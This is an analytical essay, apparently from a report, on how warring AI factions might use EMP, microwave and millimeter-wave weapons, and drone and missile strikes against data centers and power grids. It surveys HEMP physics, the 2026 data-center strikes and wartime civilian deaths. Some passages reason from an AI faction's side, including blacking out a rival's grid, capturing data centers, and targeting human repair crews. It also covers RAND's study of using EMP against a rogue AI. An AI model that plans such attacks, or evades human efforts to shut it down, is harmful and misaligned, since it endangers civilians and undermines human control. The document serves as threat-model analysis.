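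The US Defense Department developed the Active Denial System for use against people. It uses millimeter waves, which are shorter than microwaves and heat the water and fat in the skin. In tests, the discomfort made people move away, according to GAO. Anyone unable to leave the beam could presumably suffer burns.

A faction hoping to capture a site intact might prefer this device to a microwave weapon, because it could drive away guards and technicians. It would probably also disrupt the electronics less than microwaves of the same strength, since it generally takes a stronger field to disrupt electronics as the frequency rises above 1 GHz. But it would have little effect on staff behind thick walls and would not drive away robots.

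## Electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere can create a strong electromagnetic field over millions of square kilometers almost instantly, a far larger area than any microwave weapon can cover. This burst is called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The explosion would do almost no direct harm to people on the ground, because its blast and heat stay far overhead and it causes no local fallout. People would be harmed later if the pulse caused a long power outage.

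### How one explosion makes three pulses

About 0.1% of the explosion's energy comes out as gamma rays, according to *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The gamma rays travel at the speed of light until they meet air dense enough to stop them, mostly between 40 and 20 kilometers up. There they knock electrons off air molecules and send them forward at high speed. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths the same way, and their combined motion forms an electric current that gives off radio waves, much as the current in a broadcasting antenna does.

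The radio waves travel down at the same speed as the gamma rays, so each layer of air adds its waves in step with those from the layers above. Over tens of kilometers of air, they build up into a single sharp pulse, called E1. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) gives its peak as 50,000 volts per meter (V/m) at the place on the ground where the field is strongest. The pulse reaches that peak in 2.5 billionths of a second and is over in about a millionth of a second.

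The same process also limits E1. Each fast electron frees tens of thousands of slower ones, which make the air conduct electricity, and conducting air short-circuits the field. A much larger yield (the energy of the explosion) therefore doesn't produce a much stronger E1. Yields range from a few kilotons of TNT to tens of megatons, but Savage and colleagues think the strongest E1 fields from all known weapons differ by only about a factor of ten. Some small weapons produce a stronger pulse than some large ones.

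E2 comes from gamma rays that have scattered once and from gamma rays that neutrons create when they hit the air. It lasts up to about a second and reaches about 100 V/m. It resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike, which most power equipment can withstand. E2 could do more damage if E1 had just burned out the lightning protection.

E3 comes from the explosion's hot, electrically conducting debris, which pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside and then disturbs it again as the debris rises. The magnetic field at the ground below changes slowly for a few minutes, much as it does in a severe solar storm. The resulting electric field is only tens of volts per kilometer, more than half a million times weaker than the peak of E1, but it acts along the whole length of a power line. At 20 volts per kilometer, a 300-kilometer line picks up 6,000 volts, which drives a nearly steady current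 through the transformers at each end.

Transformers are built for alternating current. A steady current magnetizes the iron core too strongly, so the transformer heats up and draws extra power from the grid. If many transformers do this at once, the voltage across a region can collapse. The worst-affected transformers may also burn out, and a large one often takes more than two years to replace.

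The voltage E1 produces in a line grows little once the line is longer than about a kilometer, and high-voltage equipment can tolerate most of it. The electronics that control the grid are more vulnerable. Their control cables normally carry signals of a few volts, but Savage and colleagues calculate that a 100-meter cable lying on the ground picks up about 380 to 780 volts on average, depending on the height of the burst, and that some cables pick up thousands.

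| Part | How long it lasts | Strength at the worst place | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | About a millionth of a second | 50,000 V/m | Electronics with cables attached; insulators and small transformers on local power lines |
| E2 | Up to about a second | 100 V/m | Little, unless E1 has disabled the lightning protection |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Long transmission lines and their large transformers |

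### How far the pulse reaches

E1 reaches every place on the ground that has a straight line of sight to the burst. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers) and h is the height of the burst, the distance along the ground to the edge of this region is

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h)).

For a burst at 400 kilometers, R / (R + h) is 0.941, the angle is 0.3455 radians, and d is about 2,200 kilometers. The region covers about 15 million square kilometers, nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States. A burst at 100 kilometers reaches about 1,100 kilometers in each direction.

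The field is far from even inside these circles, so they give a misleading picture of the damage. E1 is strongest where the line of sight from the burst crosses the Earth's magnetic field at about a right angle, and it almost disappears where the two run parallel. In one sample calculation by Savage and colleagues, the average peak field over the whole region was about a tenth of the highest. Raising the burst exposes more ground but generally weakens the pulse.

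### What happened in 1962

All the direct evidence about these pulses comes from a few American and Soviet tests in 1962. Both countries then moved their testing underground before anyone had a complete theory of E1.

On the night of July 8, 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Honolulu, about 1,445 kilometers away, some streetlights went out, burglar alarms and air raid sirens went off, and a telephone company's microwave link failed. Kauai lost its communications with the other islands, according to *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022).

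The streetlights became the most widely quoted case of pulse damage, so Charles Vittitoe of Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the records in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (1989). He reported that about 30 strings of lights failed, roughly 1% of the lights on the island. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. In each failed circuit, a small fuse-like disk had to be replaced, which took a worker about five minutes. The lamps and lines were undamaged.

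Another explanation was that the flash had triggered the light sensors that controlled the streetlights. Vittitoe rejected it, partly because the sensors had built-in delays and a witness on a hillside saw no widespread switching. He estimated that E1 reached about 5,600 V/m at Honolulu, and thought this accurate to within a factor of two. He calculated that the voltage in the circuit he studied was right at the threshold for breaking the disks, which would explain why only some strings failed. Savage and colleagues quote a calculation with a wider margin, in which the pulse drove 140 amperes through the failed strings when about 14 would have been enough.

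The 5,600 V/m field from Starfish Prime was about a ninth of the worst-case field, and it hit an island whose electronics were mostly vacuum tubes and heavy switches. The explosion also filled part of near-Earth space with fast electrons, which damaged several satellites over the following months.

The Soviet tests are more informative because they took place over land. In October and November 1962, the Soviet Union exploded three weapons of about 300 kilotons each over Kazakhstan, at heights of about 60 to 290 kilometers. Vladimir Loborev, a Soviet-era researcher, described some of the damage at a conference in 1994. An overhead communication line failed, and so did a buried one more than 600 kilometers from the point beneath the burst. Insulators on power lines broke down, and some lines fell to the ground. Diesel generators failed, and the pulse affected antenna systems. Savage and colleagues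 say the slower parts of the pulse probably contributed to the failures of the communication lines, and attribute the rest of the damage to E1.

The Kazakh grid was sparse, and its equipment was old-fashioned even for 1962. The same pulse would probably do more damage today because there are far more electronics and they run at much lower voltages. But many modern devices have protection against static electricity, which also helps against E1. Laboratory tests can't fully settle the matter because engineers usually send a pulse into one socket of one device at a time, while a real pulse would hit every cable in a substation together.

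### Two American assessments

According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*, Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2001 after several experts warned that American infrastructure was vulnerable. The Commission concluded unanimously that a pulse is one of a few threats that could put American society at risk of catastrophic consequences. It also thought that an attacker would not need great sophistication. Its chairman, William Graham, put the point more strongly, saying that after such an attack "a widespread protracted blackout is inevitable," as quoted in Radasky and Pry's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Attack*.

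The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose members account for about 90% of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States, reached a less alarming conclusion in 2019. It spent three years testing equipment and modeling the grid, using pulse scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019). The results suggested that a pulse could damage electronics on the grid and bring down the voltage across a region. But EPRI found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years, Power Magazine reports.

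The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a military-led group, objected strongly to EPRI's work. It began reviewing that work in the spring at a meeting of nearly 200 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). The task force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the country would not be effectively protected if policymakers relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions.

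Much of the disagreement comes from what each side assumed. EPRI modeled a single burst, according to EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from the utilities' trade association. EPRI's research covered only the high-voltage transmission system that moves power over long distances, not power stations, local lines or the companies that supply fuel and telephone service. Randy Horton, who worked on the study, said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that he didn't want people to think EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse "would hit everything."

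The Commission instead asked what happens when many systems fail together. A utility needs telephones and fuel trucks to restart a grid, but the telephone company and filling stations need power from that grid. This is a real danger, but nobody has a tested model of it for a whole country, so the Commission's fears rest more on judgment than EPRI's findings do. Outsiders also can't check the assumed strength of the pulse well, because the details depend on weapon designs and much of the research is secret.

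The two sides agree more about the initial blackout than about how long it would last. Savage and colleagues cite Oak Ridge researchers who thought in the 1980s and early 1990s that E1 might cause some local outages, and a 1993 Lawrence Livermore study that found several bursts could cause major ones. They also cite 2002 work for the EMP Commission, which found that regional outages were possible under some conditions. Both sides therefore accept that a regional blackout is possible. Whether it lasts days or a year depends on how much equipment burns out and how many spares and repair crews remain.

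Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies*, propose ways for operators to limit the effects of E3 using their existing grid-control software. This might save many transformers, but it would work less well if E1 had knocked out the control equipment a few seconds earlier.

EPRI's assumptions probably wouldn't hold in a war between AI factions. A faction that had nuclear weapons and wanted to disable its rival's grid would have little reason to stop at one burst, and might attack substations and control software at the same time. EPRI's conclusion might still be right about a single burst followed by normal repairs, but it offers little reassurance about a grid under repeated attack.

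### What the pulse would do to AI systems

A data center's building weakens the pulse before it reaches most of the electronics. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization, says that a building with metal siding and no windows would provide 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth. Concrete and masonry provide less.

Where the pulse is strongest on the ground, such a building would reduce the field from 50,000 V/m outside to about 5,000 V/m inside. In the test results from the previous section, extremely short pulses began to upset equipment at 2,000 V/m and to damage it at about 5,000 V/m. The field would be much weaker in most places. If it were a tenth of the maximum outside, the average in the sample calculation, it would be about 500 V/m inside. That is below both thresholds, though longer microwave pulses seriously upset modern electronics at the same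 strength. So a pulse might crash many servers and burn out some near where it is strongest, but it seems unlikely to destroy most of the chips on a continent.

Cables could let more of the pulse into a data center than its walls do. Optical fiber without metal carries no electric current, so the fiber links that connect most data centers are fairly safe. Power cables and the wires to outdoor cooling equipment are more exposed. An owner can fit devices where each cable enters the building to divert surges to the ground.

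Full protection takes a closed metal shell, as it does against microwaves. Even a thin crack between two plates can leak, so the best shells have welded seams. Doors need conducting seals. Cooling air can enter through a bundle of narrow metal tubes, because radio waves can't travel down a tube that is too narrow for their wavelength, but a loose wire through one of the tubes would carry the pulse inside. The American military standard for critical sites calls for 80 decibels of shielding, which would reduce a field of 50,000 V/m to 5 V/m. A faction that expected nuclear war could build new sites this way, but the shielding would not protect the power lines that supply them.

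The power supply is the weaker point. Large data centers have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or two. Some Soviet generators failed in 1962, and modern ones depend on electronic controllers. Even if every generator started, a site drawing hundreds of megawatts would need a working cooling system and constant fuel deliveries by truck.

Spare chips would probably survive, because a chip in storage is switched off and has no long wires attached. Metal packaging would protect it further. The pulse from an explosion 400 kilometers above North America would not affect a faction's computers and backup copies in Europe and Asia, so the faction would lose compute in only one region, for as long as the power was out.

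The pulse stops a rival from using its chips by cutting off their power, but most of the chips still work, so whoever restores power first can use them. A faction that wanted to capture data centers might prefer a pulse to bombing them, if it could bring its own generators.

### RAND's study of a pulse against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) comes closest to assessing this weapon against an AI. Vermeer asks whether the United States could use nuclear explosions in space to destroy the electronics running an AI that has spread around the world, is outside human control and threatens humanity's survival. The idea depends on E1, and he treats the damage E3 would do to the grid mainly as a drawback.

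Vermeer concludes that covering a large area with a strong pulse would take many weapons. The pulse from one burst reaches more than a million square kilometers, but its field exceeds three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Each burst ionizes the upper atmosphere, so the attacker would also have to wait an unknown time before the next one.

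The plan would also need the field to break enough electronics. Vermeer thinks it is uncertain whether it would, in large part because of shielded buildings, and that nobody can find out without setting off a real pulse. He is also unsure whether the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, humans would have crippled their own power and communications for little gain.

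Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. From the ground, an American weapon exploding over another country would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks these conditions are very unlikely to all be met. If the locations of the AI's computers are known, he thinks cutting electricity to a data center or region would probably be better.

Some of Vermeer's objections are weaker when the attacker is an AI faction. It would not need to cover the planet, only the areas where its rival's compute and power plants are. It might also care much less about crippling human society, which is the main drawback in his account. And it could target the grid with E3, which affects a large region, without relying on E1 to destroy servers.

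The pulse would hit all equipment within its reach, including that of the faction that used it. Factions that rent space in the same cloud regions could hardly use it against each other. An AI that still depended on tens of millions of human workers, as Cotra estimates today's AIs do, would cut off the power those workers rely on. The faction would also need nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them, and human governments that owned such weapons would treat their use as an attack on themselves. A pulse would suit a faction that had most of its compute on another continent, or one that had already hardened its sites and no longer needed many people.

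### What a blackout does to people

Savage and colleagues say that the pulse is the only radiation from the weapon that reaches the ground or the air up to about 15 kilometers. By their figures, E1 delivers about 0.1 joules per square meter, tens of thousands of times less than public exposure limits allow a person to absorb in half an hour. Someone looking straight at the explosion could injure their eyes, and a few people might die when machines around them failed.

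The larger danger comes from the loss of electricity, starting with its effect on water. Most cities pump their water, and the tanks that keep up the pressure hold perhaps a day's supply. Without pumps, the taps run dry and sewage may back up. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. People who depend on home oxygen or breathing machines are in danger within hours, and people on dialysis within days. Insulin keeps for about a month without refrigeration, and then patients need a new supply.

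Food would take longer to run out. A refrigerator keeps food safe for a few hours without power, and most supermarkets hold only a few days of stock. Savage and colleagues doubt that more than a very small fraction of cars would stop working, but fuel could be hard to get. If refineries and pipelines stayed down, trucks would stop delivering food even though farms had plenty.

### The claim that 90% would die

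The most widely repeated figure is that up to 90% of Americans could die within a year. It traces to a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee in July 2008. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, described the plot of *One Second After*, a then unpublished novel by William Forstchen in which a pulse shuts down the country and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham said it was in the correct range.

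Graham explained that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't produce their own food. He thought a basically rural economy might support about 30 million, or 10%. So the figure comes from a novel and an expert's quick estimate of how many people the land could support without modern infrastructure, not from a model. Later advocates have often attributed it to the Commission itself.

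Graham's estimate of the number of survivors seems too low even if its assumptions are accepted. The United States had about 76 million people in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity. Those farmers had millions of horses and knew how to work with them, and a modern country could not go back to such methods in one season. But it would also have tractors, trucks, stored grain and some working refineries. 90% of the population would die only if almost nothing were repaired for a year, almost no help arrived from abroad, and people did not move to where the food was.

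### How many people have died in long outages

The worst well-studied long blackout was in Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The first official count was 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died over the next six months than would normally be expected. A Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017, with a margin of error from about 800 to 8,500. In that survey, about a third of the deaths came from delayed or interrupted medical care.

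In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants in Texas, and more than four million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold. BuzzFeed News analyzed excess deaths and estimated the total at about 700. Some people died of carbon monoxide poisoning when they tried to heat their homes with cars or grills.

New York City lost power for about a day in August 2003. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths, a rise of 28%. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the extra deaths were from disease.

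A blackout could be much deadlier during extreme heat. Brian Stone of Georgia Tech and his colleagues simulated a two-day blackout in three American cities during a heat wave, with power returning gradually over the next three days. In Phoenix, where almost every home relies on air conditioning, they estimated that about half the population would need medical care and about 13,000 people would die. Nobody has tested this prediction, and many residents might leave the city or gather in cooled buildings with generators.

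| Event | How long the power was out | Estimated deaths | Deaths per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | 90 | 1 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 to 700 | 1 to 2 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Weeks to eleven months | 2,975 in six months | 90 |
| Phoenix (simulated) | Two days, then gradual return | 13,000 | 800 |

If people across the United States died at Puerto Rico's rate, about 300,000 would die in six months, or closer to 500,000 on the Harvard estimate. This would be one of the worst disasters in the country's history, but the death rate would be about a thousand times lower than 90%.

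Puerto Rico is an imperfect guide to how many people a pulse would kill. The hurricane also wrecked homes and blocked roads, which a pulse wouldn't do, so some of those deaths had nothing to do with electricity. On the other hand, the mainland sent food, fuel, generators and thousands of line workers, and many people left the island. If half a continent lost power, fewer places could send help or take people in. Deaths would probably be low at first in mild weather, then rise faster as medicines and fuel ran out. Millions of deaths seem possible if the outage lasted for months with little outside help.

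In a war between AI factions, help would be harder to get because hospitals and data centers need the same diesel, repair crews and spare transformers. A faction fighting for its survival would want data centers supplied and repaired first, and it might attack the crews repairing a grid that its rival shares with nearby cities.

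## Missile and drone strikes on computing sites

A faction that wanted to stop one data center without blacking out a region could hit it with an ordinary missile or drone. Until 2026 there was little evidence of how well a modern data center would withstand such a strike. That year Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and by autumn Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's data centers.

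### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its leader. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged. These appear to be the first military strikes on a major cloud company's data centers. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* reports that a drone landed near the Bahrain site, while *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone.

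Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Private communications companies have been attacked in earlier wars. According to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, American forces attacked the lines of a British-owned telegraph company in Cuba in 1898, and a tribunal later accepted that this was justified because the company carried military messages.

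AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. Nearly 60 of its online services went down. The Czech site Volný (2026), citing an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained, reports that one building in the Emirates took a direct hit, which put 14 racks (cabinets of servers) out of service and affected five more. Water from the fire-suppression system got into the building, and the cooling failed. The document describes the hit on a second building as indirect, with a smaller fire, although AWS had publicly described two direct hits.

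Drones disrupted the Bahrain sites again on March 24, and another fire followed around the start of April. On July 21, the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) notes that no independent evidence supported the claim and that Amazon's Bahrain services had already been offline for months. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* later reported the missile strike as fact but attributed the claim of destruction to Iranian state media.

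In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are groups of data centers kept some distance apart. Its whole Bahrain region was still offline, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS had also run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

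AP and Haranas mention no deaths or injuries at the Amazon sites, though neither rules them out. The outages seem to have hurt businesses more than residents. AP called the disruption localized and limited. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery platform, moved its systems to another region overnight and said the next day that its services were fully restored. AWS says most customers have since resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

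### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

In September 2026, Russia struck several data centers and internet providers in Kyiv, temporarily cutting off about 100,000 households. Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops its own AI models. Drones hit three of its data centers in four days. The first, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to train its models, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

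| Date in 2026 | Site | What stopped | People hurt at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon, United Arab Emirates | Two sites damaged; one zone's data lost | None mentioned |
| March–April | Amazon, Bahrain | The whole region | None mentioned |
| September 23 | MiroHost, Kyiv | The whole site | None mentioned; staff were in a shelter elsewhere |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | The whole site | None |
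| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Several modules | None |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The whole site | None mentioned |

Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports no injuries at Sasovo. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* reports none at the Kaluga site either, but drones injured nine people elsewhere in that region and damaged houses.

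According to Chris Stokel-Walker's article for Scientific American, the Ukrainian web-hosting company MiroHost lost its building in a strike, but only about one in 20 of its customers were affected because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. In Russia, the founder of a dating app could not restore his service because both the service and its backup were in Yandex's cloud. Backups abroad would also protect an AI faction's weights, but not its chips.

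The strike at Vladimir disrupted more than 80 Yandex services, and people reported problems with banking apps and at supermarkets. It also damaged electrical substations and cut power in parts of the city. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* cites the governor as saying that crews had restored the heating and water and about 80% of the electricity by that morning. If strikes on data centers kill many bystanders, it will probably be through damage to utilities like this. Losing heat for weeks in a Russian January would be far more dangerous than losing it for a few hours in October.

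### Why a small warhead can stop a large building

The 14 racks that went out of service in the Emirates were probably a small share of the racks in the building. The Vladimir site, for comparison, has room for 2,880. A data center can stop even if an explosion misses nearly all its computers, because they share power and cooling.

An explosion can cut power immediately if it damages the incoming lines or the equipment that distributes electricity inside the site. Backup generators help only if they, their fuel and the wiring that connects them to the servers survive.

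AI servers can't run for long without cooling. According to Clancy and Naugle, a rack of current AI servers draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, and some racks draw up to 250. A 100-kilowatt rack gives off enough heat to warm 100 liters of water by 10°C in about 42 seconds. If the pumps stop, the chips have to slow down or shut off almost at once to avoid permanent damage, and the site does no work until someone repairs the cooling. Some sites also cool by evaporating water, so a broken water main could stop them too.

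Damage to the fiber-optic cables is usually easier to repair. Large sites often have several cable routes, and crews can splice a cut cable. A site that lost all its links could keep running, but a faction could not send it new instructions or use its results.

Fire can prolong an outage because smoke and sprinkler water can damage equipment that the blast and flames did not reach. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which attributed much of the damage at Yandex to a system that cools servers with outside air. According to the investigation, soot entered the racks and caused short circuits, cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing the AI chips could take years because of sanctions. Yandex has declined to say whether the strike affected its supercomputers, so the extent of the damage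 to its chips is uncertain.

Repairs also take longer during a war. AWS had to repair buildings, dry them out and replace electrical and cooling equipment while Bahrain was still under attack. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route, slowed deliveries and made them more expensive. An attacker could keep a site shut by striking occasionally during repairs, which would also endanger the repair crews.

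### What cheap drones and autonomy change

One-way attack drones, which crash into their targets and explode, typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. The one-gigawatt first phase of Stargate UAE, an AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, will cost about $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt. At that price, a site the size of Vladimir (40 to 50 megawatts) would cost $1.2–1.5 billion, though Vladimir probably cost much less.

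Russia claimed to have shot down 479 drones across 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir strike. If that is accurate and each drone cost $50,000, Ukraine lost about $24 million. The attack still looks worthwhile if it stops even one expensive data center from working for months. Sites can use jammers, nets or missile defenses, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls data centers "soft targets," told EnterpriseAM that hardening them is expensive.

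An autonomous drone can find its way and recognize its target without a pilot, so jamming a pilot's radio link does not stop it. Stokel-Walker reports that some newer drones transmit no control signals. Each drone also needs no trained pilot of its own, so an AI faction could guide thousands at once if it had enough drones and launch sites.

The drones in a swarm share information and divide up the work themselves, so if defenders shoot some down, the rest can take over their targets. The American military has tested a swarm of 103 small drones, and Israel used swarms in Gaza in 2021 to find and strike targets, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023).

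Autonomy speeds up planning more than flight. A typical long-range propeller drone flies at under 200 kilometers per hour, so it takes more than two and a half hours to travel 500 kilometers, which can give people time to reach a shelter. Cruise missiles fly several times faster and leave much less time, but they cost far more.

### Would accurate weapons spare bystanders?

The 2026 strikes give some support to the view that small, accurate weapons spare people. They shut down several large data centers with no reported deaths at the sites. Data centers need few people on shift, and a drone that hits the right building does little damage to the next street. Many of the injuries could come from drones that miss or from attacks on other targets nearby. Drones that defenders shoot down still fall, and in March damage from drone debris closed Dubai's airport for three days. Better guidance would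 reduce misses but would not eliminate debris.

The opposing view is that cheap, accurate weapons make it practical to attack people individually. In 2020, a remotely controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, while its operator was more than 1,000 miles away. AI corrected the operator's aim for a delay of more than a second and a half. This accuracy made it possible to kill him on a highway in Iran while his wife, who was with him, reportedly survived unhurt. Russian drone operators have also chased individual civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and a UN commission of inquiry called these attacks a crime against humanity in 2025.

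Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that small killer drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. That is within the $18–53 million estimated cost of a single North Korean nuclear warhead.

They doubted that swarms could kill a million people in the near future, partly because of production limits. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in a decade. Russia claimed to have shot down nearly a quarter of that number in one night in October 2026, although the forecast probably covered larger and more expensive aircraft. Ukraine has also reported making more than a million small drones a year. Production is therefore a weaker limit than it seemed in 2023, but delivery is still a serious limit because small drones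 have short ranges and something has to carry them near a city.

In a war between AI factions, the danger to people would depend largely on whether killing them helped one side win. Extra deaths add nothing to an attack on an unstaffed server hall. But if the rival still depended on human engineers, cheap drones would make it worth attacking a single repair truck, which would not justify a cruise missile. Accuracy would then make deliberate killing cheaper, even as it reduced accidental deaths.

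### Striking a site in order to capture it

A faction that wanted a rival's chips might still strike the building that held them. If it could cut off the power or cooling without starting a large fire, most of the chips would probably survive. The rival's models would stop running there, and any robots or defenses that depended on the site's power would fail. The attacker could then occupy the building and bring in cooling equipment and its own generators, as it could after an electromagnetic pulse. This would be slower than seizing the computers through a cyberattack, but it could work against a site the attacker couldn't hack.

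The Yandex strikes suggest a problem with this plan. If T-invariant is right about the soot, an attacker who took over such a site would have to spend months cleaning it and would find many of the chips ruined. *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (Euronews, 2026) also reports experts' estimates that restoring the damaged infrastructure could take months or years. Newer AI sites that cool their chips with liquid may draw in less soot, but broken pipes could leak onto the equipment.

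Damaged chips might still be worth taking if the war had stopped the factories that make new ones. A faction could move the surviving racks to a working data center if it had enough vehicles and a safe route. If it couldn't hold the site or remove the racks, it would have to either leave chips that its rival might repair or strike again to destroy them.

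## What attacks on war industry have done to civilians

The strikes on data centers in 2026 killed few people at the sites, but earlier attacks on war industry killed hundreds of thousands. Some died because bombs aimed at factories missed, and others because the attackers counted workers and their houses as part of the target.

### Bombs that missed the factory

In the Second World War, American bombers tried to hit particular German factories in daylight. The target area was everything within 1,000 feet (about 300 meters) of the aiming point. Only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell inside it, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of official studies written just after the war. The share peaked at 70% in February 1945. In 1943, the average bomb missed by 1,200 feet and 16% landed inside the target area, according to Air & Space Forces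 Magazine.

Clouds and smoke hid many targets, and German fighters forced the bombers to bomb in formation. The bombs fell in a pattern bigger than most factories, so those that missed landed on neighboring plants, houses or fields. In Japan, American crews at first bombed from about 30,000 feet and put fewer than 10% of their bombs in the target area. In later daylight raids from 20,000 feet or lower, 35–40% fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

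The number of people these misses killed depended on what stood around the factory. In March 1942, 235 British bombers attacked the Renault works near Paris, which built vehicles for Germany, on a night of perfect visibility. *Bomber Command and the Assault on Germany*, a chapter of an official British history, reports that only five of the 3,000 workers on duty died. But the raid killed roughly 370 people in all, most of them in the surrounding neighborhood. Within four months the plant was producing more than it had before the raid.

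Most British night raids were far less accurate than this one. In 1941 a government official compared photographs taken from the bombers with their crews' claims. About one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial center, only one in ten had.

### Workers' homes as the target

Bomber crews who could not find a factory at night could usually find a city. Tami Biddle's *Morality of British area bombing* identifies the raid on Mannheim in December 1940, shortly after the German raid on Coventry, as the first British attack on a city as such. In February 1942, the British air staff told Bomber Command to concentrate on attacking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Under this policy, called area bombing, crews generally aimed at the most built-up district of a city, whatever factories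 it had.

In March 1942, Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, made a numerical case for bombing German cities. From German raids on English cities, he estimated that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100–200 people homeless. A bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. If half the bombs hit built-up areas, they would make 20–40 million people homeless, and Germany's 58 largest towns had 22 million residents. Cherwell thought that losing a home hurt morale more than losing a friend or relative. He considered "dehousing" workers worthwhile even without direct damage to factories, according to *The Offensive at Risk*, part of an official history of the Canadian air force.

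The raids that spring supported his point about houses but not the one about the war. In late March, 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck, a port with narrow streets and old timbered buildings, and destroyed or badly damaged about 3,400 buildings, more than 90% of them residential. The raid killed 312 people and made 15,000 homeless. In April, four raids destroyed 70% of Rostock's old town, but the Heinkel aircraft works there returned to full production within three days.

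British scientists had already raised doubts. Closer study of the raids on Hull and Birmingham showed that they had cut production by no more than 5% and caused no panic. The officer who analyzed the attacks on Bristol at first thought workers' morale was an easier target than their factories, but later admitted he was wrong.

On three nights in late July and early August 1943, British bombers attacked Hamburg, where many small fires merged into a firestorm. About a third of the city's houses burned. The Survey repeated German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead, but later estimates are at most about 41,000. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like this might end the war quickly, but no later raid on a German city had the same shock effect.

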